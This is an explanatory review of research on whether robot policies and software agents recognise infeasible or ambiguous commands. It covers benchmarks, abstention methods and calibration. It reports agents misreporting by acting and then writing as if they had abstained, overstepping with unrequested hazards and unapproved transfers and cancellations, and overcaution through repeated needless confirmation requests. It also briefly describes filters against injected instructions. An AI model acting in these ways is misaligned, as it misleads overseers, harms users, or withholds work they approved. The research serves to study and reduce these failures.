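Hou and colleagues took 40 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated environment for robot arms, and rewrote the instructions so that no execution could satisfy them, leaving the scenes unchanged. Each new instruction has one of four types of conflict: it contradicts itself, names an object that isn't there, assumes a false spatial relation, or requests something physically impossible. In an invented example, "put the bowl on the plate" might become "put the lantern on the plate" in a scene without a lantern. After manual checks, 1,413 conflicts remained. Each appears with and without an added prompt to check the premises, which makes 2,826 conflict tasks. All of them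 are infeasible in this report's terms, so the benchmark doesn't cover ambiguity.

Each run with a conflict has a matching run in which the same model, starting from the same state, receives the original instruction. Hou and colleagues tested eight VLAs from five starting states per task. They first measured how often the arm completed the original task anyway. Then they compared the movements in the two runs in three ways:

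- Target approach compares how much closer the gripper gets to the original object. If it starts 40 cm away and comes within 2 cm in the valid run but only 10 cm in the conflict run, the ratio is 30/38, or 0.79.
- Trajectory similarity compares the two paths. After aligning them, the program computes e^(−d/10), where d is the average distance between matched points in centimetres. Identical paths score 1, and an average gap of 4.3 cm gives 0.65.
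- Action suppression is the reduction in the size of the movements. It is 0 if the arm moves as vigorously as before and 1 if it stays still.

The results below use the standard prompt. The last two columns cover only failures under conflict where the matching valid run succeeded, so the model could evidently do the original task.

| Model | Success, valid premise | Original task completed despite conflict | Target approach in failures | Action suppression in failures |
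|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Invalid premises reduced completion of the original task by 17.3 percentage points for π0.5 and by 56.2 points for OpenVLA, with the other models in between. But seven of the eight models still completed the original task in at least 44% of the conflict runs. When the instruction named a missing object, the average completion rate was 64.3%. Missing objects were the easiest problem for the VLMs in RoboAbstention to notice, but the VLAs mostly carried out the familiar task as if the object's name didn't matter.

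### Why failure isn't refusal

OpenVLA completed the original task least often under conflict, but it was also the weakest model on valid tasks. When it failed under conflict, its gripper still covered on average 69% of the distance it had covered towards the object in the valid run. Hou and colleagues call this pattern "failed persistence". An unusual instruction can disturb a weak policy just enough to make it miss the grasp, and if a benchmark counts only completed tasks, that failure looks like caution.

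The failures varied widely, and Hou and colleagues don't claim that all of them were failed persistence. In the quarter of failures with the closest approach, the ratio was at least 0.90 for every model. In other failures, the arm moved somewhere else. The arm hardly ever stopped, judging by the low averages for action suppression.

The evidence from trajectory similarity is weaker. Hou and colleagues emphasise that the average similarity over the first 20 actions was above 0.65 for every model, even among the failures. But the arm starts from the same position in both runs and may not get far in 20 actions. If it moves 10 cm in a straight line in the valid run, a robot that didn't move would score at least 0.6. The target approach is better evidence, because a robot that stayed still would score 0.

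Approaching the original object isn't always wrong, either. Some tasks have several steps, only one of which contains a conflict. A robot that carried out the feasible steps and then stopped would have a high approach ratio, but its behavior would be sensible if the steps were independent.

Two other studies support the general finding. In *OGAM* (2026), OpenVLA received 87 new instructions, of which 62 were infeasible and 24 feasible. It completed none of them, but in 43 of the 87 runs it carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training. Counting only completed tasks would hide this behavior and make the model look perfect on the infeasible commands. In thirteen runs, it created hazards that nobody had requested. For example, when told to put a rack in the stove, it turned the stove on and left it running.

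*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes an even simpler test that used empty, neutral or nonsense instructions. GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 started moving every time. A fine-tuned version of GR00T completed some task in 60.5% to 63.0% of these runs, although the instruction hadn't specified one.

One likely reason is that VLAs can often infer the task from the picture. *LangForce* (2026) compared a VLA trained with instructions to one trained only on images. Across 24 simulated tasks, the VLA trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the image-only one 44.6%. If each training scene goes with one task, a model can ignore the instruction with little loss in performance, and changing the instruction then won't change its behavior much. Uncertainty is also a poor warning sign in that case, because there is no reason to expect a policy that ignores the instruction to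 become less certain when the instruction becomes impossible.

Prompting had a large effect on the VLMs but didn't help the VLAs. Hou and colleagues preceded the instruction with text that told the model to check the premises and hold back if it found a conflict. With π0-FAST, this lowered completion of the original task under conflict by 20.8 percentage points, but it lowered success on valid tasks even more, by 38.8 points. With OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. None of the eight models changed in the intended direction on all the movement measures. These policies learned from short task descriptions, so they may have treated the extra text as noise.

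### Training a policy to reject false premises

Developers can train a VLA to refuse. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) built IVA, a VLA that writes a response before it moves. They trained it on valid instructions and two types of false premise. The first type names a plausible object from a related task. If the user asks the robot to close the blue safe and there is only a jar, IVA should say that it sees no safe and ask whether the user means the jar. The second type is absurd, as in "open the top elephant", and IVA should say that it can't find an elephant and stop. Unlike RoboAbstention, the training separates a correction the user can accept from an outright refusal.

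The test covered nine simulated tasks with 25 episodes each. IVA detected 100% of the plausible false premises. For the absurd ones, the text gives 97.8%, but the results for individual tasks average 95.6%. The baseline, a similar VLA trained only on valid instructions, detected none. That comparison isn't very informative, since nobody had trained the baseline to object. (The abstract in the published proceedings also gives smaller improvements than the paper itself, so the figures for individual tasks are the safest to use.)

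Training didn't noticeably reduce performance on valid instructions. IVA succeeded on 42.7% and the baseline on 38.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The paper doesn't report how often IVA rejected valid instructions, but the success rates limit how often it could have. IVA succeeded 92% of the time at sliding a block, so it rejected at most 8% of the valid instructions for that task. Both models always failed at closing a jar, so IVA could have rejected any share of the valid instructions there.

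High detection rates can also come from the wording alone. No scene in the training data contains an elephant, so a model could reject "elephant" without looking at the image. Wu and colleagues found this problem when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AbstainEQA. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 26.9% to 83.3%, with a precision of 89.1%. But when they replaced the images with random ones, it declined the same share, and precision fell by only about one point. A simple classifier that counted words did about as well. The model had learned, for example, that questions beginning with "who" tend to be unanswerable.

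IVA's plausible false premises are a better test. A safe appears in one of the nine tasks, so to reject "close the blue safe", the model has to recognise that it is looking at the jar scene. But it needs to recognise only nine kinds of scene. A stricter test would use the same instruction in two scenes that differ only in whether the object is present. Hsieh and colleagues tested IVA only in simulation, with short instructions and few distracting objects.

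Training can also teach a policy to stay still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* reports that fine-tuning on examples with no action stopped the policy from completing tasks when the instruction didn't specify one. A separate gate that checked the instruction before the policy ran also kept the arm still for five of the six model versions tested. The gate leaves the policy unchanged, but it addresses instructions that contain no task. It would also have to check the scene to catch a request for a missing object.

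### Objects that may be out of view

IVA can judge a request from one camera view because everything relevant is in front of the robot. In a house, a plate that is missing from the robot's current view may be somewhere else. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a simulated robot has to go to a particular room, search it, and then either find the object or output "not found". They had a language model rewrite existing navigation instructions, replacing the target with a plausible object that wasn't on the room's object list. An object detector then checked every view of the room to confirm that the new target was absent. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2%.

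Each instruction with a missing target has a counterpart with the same room and starting point but a target that exists. A robot that always answered "not found" would therefore be right about half the time, whereas refusing everything earns a perfect score on RoboAbstention.

Su and colleagues argue that such a robot will answer too early if it is trained in the obvious way, by adding a "not found" output to an existing navigation model and having it imitate example searches. There are many sensible ways to search a room, and the examples don't mark when a search is complete. The model therefore learns that searches end in "not found" without learning how much it must see first. DUET, a navigation model to which they added this output, saw only 69.5% of the objects in the room on average.

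In the paper's own system, ROAM, a trained navigator first gets the robot to the room. A language model then directs the search, using descriptions of each view and an estimate of how much open space lies in each direction. An object detector reports whether it has found the target. The system can output "not found" only after meeting a stopping rule, such as having no unexplored places left or using up its search budget. With GPT-3.5 directing the search, ROAM saw 82.1% of the objects.

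The main score discourages lucky guesses by multiplying the correctness of the answer by the share of objects seen and by a factor for the length of the search. A robot that correctly answers "not found" after seeing 60% of the objects and covering half the reference distance gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Searching for too long also lowers the score. On 1,436 instructions in buildings the systems hadn't seen, ROAM averaged 6.1% and DUET 4.2%.

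The separate steps are easier to interpret:

| System | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct when in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% |

The last column is the second figure divided by the first. Even in the right room, no system scored much above the 50% it could get by always giving the same answer. The more thorough searches improved this only a little. With GPT-4o, the robot searched more than twice as far as with GPT-3.5 and was right slightly more often, but the penalty for long searches reduced its main score to 5.6%.

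ROAM also made the opposite error, reporting "not found" for objects that were there. In 55.7% of these cases, the robot had never reached the right room. Another 31.0% came from problems recognising the object, and 13.3% from the search itself. A user who hears "not found" can't tell which of these happened, so the robot should also report where it looked.

Even a correct "not found" may not mean that the command is infeasible, since a plate that isn't in the kitchen may be in the lounge. Su and colleagues cite a study in which people misremembered where an object was in about one in seven trials. VLN-NF ends the task when the robot reports "not found" and leaves to future work whether the robot should then search elsewhere or ask the user.

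## AgentAbstain: missing information and impossible tasks in software agents

A software agent can often search more thoroughly than a robot. If it queries a complete database and doesn't find an order, the order probably doesn't exist, but if a robot doesn't find a plate in the kitchen, the plate may be in the next room. Software agents act by calling tools, which are functions such as "send an email" or "book a flight". Each tool takes parameters. For example, a booking tool might require an origin, a destination and a date.

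An ambiguous command to a software agent often lacks a required parameter, and the tool's description shows which one. Feasibility depends on the available tools, the agent's permissions and the state of the system. An agent may be able to delete a shared folder from an administrator's account but not from a guest's, and it can't book a seat on a full flight. The agent can look up many missing details without asking the user. In the customer-service events that Li and colleagues analysed, about nine in ten pieces of missing information concerned the world rather than the user's wishes.

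### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether software agents recognise when they shouldn't act. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail of the instruction, the data or the tools, and the agent should complete one and stop in the other. In one pair, the first task is to find the boarding pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The second omits the booking code, and several emails in the inbox would fit.

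GPT-5.4 turned material from eight existing agent benchmarks into tasks in 42 simulated systems, such as a file system or a shop's order database, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the results. A program then ran the planned tool calls for every executable task to confirm that they worked. Three of the researchers rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed. Three outside raters gave similar scores to another 40 pairs.

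About half the tasks require the agent to change something, such as sending an email, and the rest only require it to report information. To abstain correctly on the first kind, the agent must not call the critical tool, and it must also refuse, ask a question or point out the problem. Stopping silently or warning after the action doesn't count. For the second kind, only the final message matters. GPT-5.4 judged the messages and agreed with the majority of human raters on 196 of 200.

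As in RoboAbstention, questions and refusals count equally, so the scores don't separate ambiguous commands from infeasible ones. But in AgentAbstain, an agent that always stops or always acts gets no pair entirely right, and one that decides at random can expect to get at most 25% of pairs right. The check on executable tasks is lenient because it covers which tools the agent called but not the parameters, so an agent that saved the wrong ticket could still pass.

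### Results for the eight scenarios

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, none from the newest generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o had the lowest score, 33.0%. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, because each model attempted each task once and the margin of error is about 5.5 points.

The percentages below are averages over the 17 models, calculated from each model's published results. The last column covers only pairs in which the model completed the executable task.

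| Scenario | Example | Both tasks right | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | Send "the patient's record", without naming the patient | 51% | 63% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% | 48% |
| Conflicting constraints | Find a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% | 37% |
| High-stakes action | Post the user's salary details to a company channel | 36% | 52% |
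| Insufficient tools | Send a Slack message with only email tools | 67% | 78% |
| Tool failure | The only tool for searching the records always returns an error | 56% | 76% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 pm, the calendar says 3 pm | 28% | 32% |
| Emergent risk | Files in a folder to be cleaned up carry a "do not delete" label | 55% | 72% |

Agents handled missing tools better than missing parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained every time a tool was missing, counting only tasks whose executable version they had completed. But the average abstention rate was only 37% for contradictory instructions, which are just as impossible to carry out.

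A likely explanation is that agents are worst at recognising problems that don't stop them from acting. A missing or broken tool stops the agent, but an agent given contradictory constraints can ignore one and book a flight anyway. It can also guess a missing parameter, or trust the calendar over the user. RoboAbstention found a similar pattern in robot planners, which noticed missing objects far more often than duplicates.

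Some of the high-stakes commands are clear under the definitions used here. In one, the user tells the agent to permanently delete every file in a folder. It is clear what the user wants, and the agent can do it, but Liu and colleagues want it to ask for confirmation first. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it has nothing to do with uncertainty about what the user meant.

### Acting too readily and stopping too readily

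On average, the models completed 80.6% of the executable tasks and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. Only Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the executable tasks but abstained correctly on only 65.4% of the others.

An agent can fail an executable task by stopping needlessly or by calling the wrong tools. Liu and colleagues separated these errors with signal detection theory, which describes each model by how well it tells the two kinds of task apart and how readily it acts. Their estimates imply that Opus 4.7 needlessly refused or asked on about 19% of the executable tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro more often made the opposite mistake of acting when it should have stopped, so the two models' overall scores were almost the same.

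The measure of how well a model tells the tasks apart ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the theory's usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.93. Gemini 3 Flash has an AUROC of about 0.85 by the same conversion, yet it got only 40.1% of pairs right because it acted too readily. Adding an instruction about when to stop raised this to 62.9%. In the AbstainEQA tests on robots, such prompts mostly made small models decline more questions of every kind. Refusing everything would have lowered the score in AgentAbstain, so the improvement there is more convincing, although Liu and colleagues wrote one of the two instructions they tried with the eight scenarios in mind. Whether such an instruction helps depends on how readily the model acted without it.

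In 19.7% of runs where they should have abstained, agents delivered a result without indicating a problem. In another 17.8% of these runs, they withheld the action but never told the user why. In the most dangerous type of failure, which occurred in 2.6%, agents acted and then wrote as if they had abstained. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three called a tool to transfer $5 million, and the payment failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

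The models also weren't more cautious when the task would change something. They refused or asked in 63% of those runs and in 62% of the runs that only required a report. In the three scenarios where the problem emerges during the task, the agent had already seen the evidence and carried on in 74% of the failures, so more lookups wouldn't have prevented most of them.

### Uncertainty over tool parameters

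AgentAbstain tests behaviour without measuring uncertainty. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, describe SAGE-Agent, which uses a measured uncertainty to decide when to ask. It doesn't take this from token probabilities or repeated answers, but from the values that each parameter could have. A language model proposes possible tool calls and marks any parameter it doesn't know. A program then gives each parameter a certainty:

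- 1 if the model has filled it in
- 1/n if it is unknown and has n possible values
- 0.0001 if it is unknown and has unlimited possible values, as with free text

Multiplying these gives the certainty of the whole call. If it is high enough, the agent makes the call. Otherwise, the language model writes several questions, and the program computes each one's expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

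EVPI(q) = E[max over calls of P(call | answer to q)] − max over calls of P(call)

This is the agent's average chance of picking the right call after hearing the answer, minus its chance now.

Suppose a user says "Book me a flight from Boston to Denver next week" and there are seats on five days in two cabins, giving ten equally likely bookings. Asking for the date would leave two bookings and raise the agent's chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.5, so that question is worth 0.4. Asking for the cabin would leave five bookings and raise the chance to only 0.2, so that question is worth 0.1 and the agent asks for the date first. Once it knows the date, the cabin question is worth 0.5, because the answer would raise the chance from 0.5 to 1. If a search had shown seats only on Thursday, the agent wouldn't have needed to ask for the date.

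To discourage repetition, the program subtracts 0.5 for each earlier question about the same parameter. The agent stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely call.

The calculation has three weaknesses. It treats a parameter as certain whenever the language model has filled it in, so if the model fills in Monday without being given a date, the agent won't ask when the user wants to fly. CLARA has the same problem when a planner always makes the same substitution. The calculation also treats all possible values as equally likely, so the agent still asks someone who always flies economy which cabin they want. Finally, it can't lead to a refusal. If every flight is full, the date has no possible values and 1/n is undefined. The agent can only ask or make the call, although it can ask another question if the call fails.

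#### Fewer questions, but little evidence on refusal

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on their own benchmark, ClarifyBench, in which a language model plays the user. The table compares SAGE-Agent, using GPT-4o, with whichever of the four baselines made the most correct tool calls.

| Request | Correct calls, SAGE-Agent | Correct calls, best baseline | Questions per task, SAGE-Agent | Questions per task, that baseline |
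|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 71.7% | 68.1% | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Ambiguous | 59.7% | 55.7% | 1.39 | 2.56 |
| Infeasible | 67.3% | 65.3% | 1.26 | 2.63 |

SAGE-Agent's main benefit was asking about half as many questions. Its lead in correct calls was only 2 to 4 percentage points. The paper's headline improvement of 7% to 39% on ambiguous requests is relative, and corresponds to 4 to 17 percentage points depending on the baseline. SAGE-Agent also asked almost as many questions about fully specified requests as about ambiguous ones. Some of these questions may concern the follow-up requests in the tasks, but an agent that recognised clear commands should have asked far fewer.

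ClarifyBench's infeasible requests would cause an error if the agent followed them literally, for example because of an invalid parameter. The benchmark scores these requests by comparing the agent's tool calls with a reference set. This rewards the agent for repairing the request, so the results don't show whether it can decline.

Suri and colleagues also used the certainty of a call to train small models to choose between calling a tool, asking, declining and answering directly. They multiplied the reward for a tool call by its certainty and the reward for a question by one minus the certainty. On When2Call, an existing benchmark for this choice, the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% after training with an unweighted reward. But the multiplier for declining is always 1, so the model has to learn when to decline from the labels rather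 than from its uncertainty. The annotation rules in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserve "cannot answer" for cases where no realistic clarification would help, which is close to this report's definition of an infeasible command.

### Impossible tasks in benchmarks that reward completion

Many agent benchmarks give credit only for completed tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that this creates a "compliance bias", an incentive for agents to proceed when they shouldn't. An agent that guesses a missing record number may pass by luck, while one that stops to ask may run out of steps. They cite an earlier finding that graders for web agents give zero both for abstaining and for leaking the user's credit card number.

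Adding impossible tasks to such a benchmark doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite a finding that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o. If the right outcome is an unchanged database, an agent can reach it by doing nothing. OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer, also includes some infeasible tasks, and an agent that gave up on every task would get those right.

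Liu and colleagues describe a related project by Luo, Wen and Wang, which adapts benchmarks for online shopping and command-line work. Some tasks become infeasible because the item isn't for sale or a prerequisite is missing. The test also measures how quickly agents stop, because a simple pass mark wouldn't show the time wasted by an agent that searches the shop for an hour before correctly giving up.

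### Informed abstention and the cost of interruptions

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose "informed abstention", in which a program outside the model checks each tool call before it runs. If something is missing, the program blocks the call, records the reason and starts one of several responses:

- A specification gap means that the call lacks a required detail. If a company has two employees named Sarah and the user says "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah.
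- A verification gap means that the agent can't confirm something its next step depends on, such as whether a server has restarted. It should make one limited check and, if that fails, hand the matter to a person.
- An authority gap means that nobody has explicitly approved a consequential action. The agent should state exactly what it is about to do and request approval.

The difference between the first two matters because asking the user often can't resolve a verification gap. The user knows which Sarah they meant, but may know no more than the agent about the server. A verification gap doesn't make the command infeasible either, since the restart may have worked. It is therefore better for the agent to hand over to someone who can investigate than to ask the user to rephrase or tell them the task is impossible.

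One objection to agents that keep stopping is that people delegate work to avoid supervising it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this concern in simulated personnel and server-management tasks. The agent was supposed to stop in 120 hazardous tasks and proceed in 24 where the user had supplied everything needed, including explicit approval. Each cell below gives the share of the hazardous tasks in which the agent stopped, followed by the share of the approved tasks that it completed.

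| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 approved tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The external check did much better for most of the seven models tested, although it made Llama less useful than with no policy. The true safety figures may be slightly higher than the table shows. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9% to 12.5% of hazardous tasks to cases where the model refused before calling a tool, so the external check had nothing to block.

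Even with the external check, the agents failed to complete between two and six of the 24 approved tasks (about 8% to 25%), depending on the model. If each of ten consequential steps in a job had an independent 8% chance of a needless stop, about 57% of jobs would be interrupted at least once. At 25% per step, about 94% would be. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites human–computer interaction research that found that the timing of an interruption affects people's performance, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one.

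Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian reply that developers can adjust how explicit an approval must be and which tools require one. They also point out that companies tend to give too little weight to the harm from an unauthorised action, because it may appear much later, while interruptions are immediately visible. Both points are plausible, but the experiment compared the external check with other approaches and didn't vary its strictness. It also included only 24 approved tasks, so it gives at best a rough estimate of how often the check would interrupt legitimate work.

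A fixed level of strictness may be the wrong goal, because the same doubt can matter much more in one task than in another. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead weigh the expected benefit of each question against the effort of answering it, so the same uncertainty can justify a question in medical diagnosis but not in a casual game.

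## Calibration when there are three categories

Most of the systems above set one threshold from a single pool of labelled examples. That threshold can be right for the pool overall and still lead to the wrong response for many ambiguous or infeasible commands. Those categories are usually small, their share varies from place to place, and mistakes about them differ in how serious they are.

### An average that hides the small categories

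As an illustration, take 100 invented commands and a coverage target of 90%:

| Category | Commands | Right answer in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| Ambiguous | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Infeasible | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The agent meets its target but misses half of the infeasible commands. Average coverage weights each category by how common it is, so the clear commands count the most. The agent could miss all eight infeasible commands and still reach 92% by covering everything else.

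*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the average error rate is at most ε, the error rate in any category with share p can be as high as ε/p. If ε is 10% and infeasible commands make up 8% of the total, ε/p is more than 100%, so the average doesn't limit the error rate on infeasible commands.

The paper studies software agents that read emails and web pages containing hidden instructions. A filter checks each field of a tool call, such as the recipient or the text of a message, and blocks the call if outside text seems to have altered the field. On one benchmark, a filter with a 10% limit on average errors let through altered fields only 2.9% of the time overall, but it let through every altered field that determined where an action went, such as a recipient or an account. With a separate threshold for each type of field and a 1% limit, the error rate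 for those fields was at most 0.3% on all six models tested. But with this protection, agents completed only 9.9% of their tasks in replayed runs where a blocked call simply failed, compared with 35.1% without a filter.

The same thing happens when language models answer questions. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a single threshold met the target on average across multiple-choice questions but missed it within individual subject categories. A threshold that adapted to the question came closer to the target in each category.

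### A threshold for each category

The remedy is to run conformal prediction once per category. It is easiest to apply when the prediction set contains labels ("clear", "ambiguous", "infeasible") and not actions. For each label k, the engineer computes a threshold q̂ₖ in the same way as KnowNo's q̂, but only from the calibration commands that have that label. For a new command, the agent keeps every label that passes its own threshold:

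keep label k if confidence in k ≥ 1 − q̂ₖ

The agent doesn't need to be given the true category, because it tests each label separately. The ranking argument behind KnowNo's guarantee then applies within each category, so the set contains "infeasible" for at least 90% of infeasible commands, however rare they are.

A planner whose sets contain actions can't do quite the same, because it's unclear which category's cut-off applies. It could calibrate a cut-off for each category and always use the lowest. This would protect every category, but the sets would be larger and the planner would ask more questions about clear commands.

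Both versions need labelled examples of every category. The minimum per category is 1/ε − 1, which is 9 for a target of 90% and 19 for 95%. With fewer, that category's label goes into every set. With only nine, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores, and there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that its true coverage is below 80%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which all the thresholds have to hold simultaneously with a chosen confidence. For three categories, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, its formula requires at least 46 examples of each category. If 8% of commands are infeasible, as in the illustration, an engineer would have to label about 575 commands to find 46 infeasible ones.

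Existing datasets can fall well short of this. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, collected 258 Persian instructions for photographs of real homes and offices. Twenty-three are ambiguous and 13 infeasible, including one that is both:

| Part of the dataset | Total | Ambiguous | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for prompts | 120 | 17 | 6 |
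| Validation | 39 | 0 | 2 |
| Test | 99 | 6 | 5 |

The researchers built the dataset to evaluate planners, not to calibrate thresholds. The validation part has no ambiguous examples and only two infeasible ones, so calibrating on it would put both labels in every prediction set. Using all 258 instructions would meet the minimum of nine examples per label, but not the stricter minimum of 46, and would leave nothing for testing. The counts also don't show how often people give unclear instructions, because the team deliberately made some clear ones ambiguous.

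When some categories have too few calibration examples, a common solution is to merge them. Ding and colleagues, in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023), group categories with similar scores and calibrate one threshold per group, which works well with 100 or more categories. With only three, merging the two small ones would remove the distinction between asking and declining. Rahman and colleagues merged passwords and other credentials with other high-risk fields because their calibration samples contained between 0 and 22 credential fields, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. Their guarantee therefore covers the merged group but not credentials alone.

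### When the mix of commands changes

Now move the agent from the first illustration to a place where 40% of commands are clear, 30% ambiguous and 30% infeasible. If it does exactly as well as before within each category, its average coverage is:

0.4 × 97.5% + 0.3 × 66.7% + 0.3 × 50% = 74%

Average coverage has fallen by 16 percentage points, although the agent has not changed. If coverage had been 90% in every category, the average would have stayed at 90% for any mix of the three categories.

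Statisticians call this label shift. The categories become more or less common, but the commands within each category look the same as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), point out that thresholds calibrated per category remain valid under this kind of change. Other changes need other remedies:

| What changes | Example | Remedy | What it assumes |
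|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of categories | Guests give more ambiguous commands | A threshold per category, or reweighted examples | Commands within each category look the same |
| Scenes or wording | A new kitchen with unfamiliar objects | Give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs | The same input keeps its label, and the old examples include similar inputs |
| Robot or user | An arm with a shorter reach, or a user with stronger preferences | Label new examples | The new examples are typical of the new setting |

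Reweighting for a new mix multiplies each calibration example's weight by its category's new share divided by its old share. In the illustration, a clear example would have a weight of 0.5, an ambiguous one 2.5 and an infeasible one 3.75. This restores average coverage but doesn't guarantee coverage within a category. It also relies heavily on the eight infeasible examples, and the 100 weighted examples give only about as much precision as 48 unweighted ones. The engineer also needs to know the new mix or estimate it from unlabelled commands.

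Derner tried such an estimate in the CATWAY experiments, which included two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot. The share of clear commands fell from 41% in the household test to 24% in the new settings. A program estimated the new mix of categories from the model's unlabelled answers and adjusted the model's probabilities to match. The adjustment raised the average penalty per decision from 0.052 to 0.213, where one needless question counts as 1. The new settings also had different robots, safety rules and kinds of infeasible command, so the assumption that each category looks the same across settings was probably wrong.

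Unlabelled commands can't solve the problem in general. Two households might own the same mugs and use the same words, but in one everyone has a favourite mug and in the other nobody minds which they get. "Bring the mug" is ambiguous in the first and clear in the second, yet a robot that only records commands and camera images would collect identical data in both. Han and colleagues prove more generally that, without a known link between the old setting and the new one, two situations can produce the same unlabelled data but require different thresholds. A method that works in both has to produce unnecessarily large sets in one of them. Labelled examples from the new setting help with this, but more unlabelled data doesn't.

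Separate thresholds may still make an agent more robust in practice. Rahman and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed and tested them on eight combinations of new models and new attacks. Separate conformal thresholds stayed within the error limit in all eight, while a single conformal threshold did so in 57.5% of cases on average. Separate thresholds set without the conformal correction also stayed within the limit every time, so the gain came from separating the thresholds. These results were not guaranteed, because the new conditions differed from the calibration data.

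Pooling fails in a similar way when the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated on a mixture of all 12 combinations of precision and temperature, then ran the models at low precision and low temperature. Average coverage on MMLU-Pro was 68.6%, compared with about 90% when they calibrated for that combination alone.

### Base rates and needless questions

A score can rank commands well and still cause mostly needless questions. As another illustration, take 1,000 commands, of which 900 are clear. A threshold flags 20% of the clear commands, as CLARA's 80th percentile is meant to, and catches 80% of the unclear ones:

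- 180 of the 900 clear commands exceed the threshold.
- 80 of the 100 unclear commands exceed it.
- Of the 260 alarms, 180 (69%) are therefore needless.

If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.88, about the same as CLARA's best result on SaGC. But only a third of SaGC's commands are clear, so the same threshold would produce about 67 needless alarms and 533 justified ones per 1,000 commands. Only 11% of the alarms would be needless. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of command is.

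A higher threshold causes fewer needless alarms but misses more unclear commands. Under the same bell curves, a threshold that flags only 5% of clear commands would cause 45 needless alarms and catch about 52 of the 100 unclear commands. That is 135 fewer needless alarms than with the first threshold, but the agent carries out about 28 more unclear commands. The first threshold is therefore the better choice only if carrying out an unclear command is at least five times as bad as a needless alarm, which can't be determined from the ranking.

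The base rate of unclear commands is also hard to know before deployment, since benchmark designers choose how many to include. Derner suggests monitoring how often users answer a clarifying question by confirming the command unchanged, which requires no labeling. A rising share would indicate that the agent is asking too often.

### Choosing the response with the lowest expected cost

The simplest cost rule has two options, acting and holding back. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) writes it as:

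act if P(acting is right) ≥ cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of holding back wrongly)

If a wrong action is five times as bad as a needless delay, the agent should act when it is at least 5/6, or 83%, sure. The paper reports that language models without special training fail to apply even this rule, which is a reason to do the calculation outside the model.

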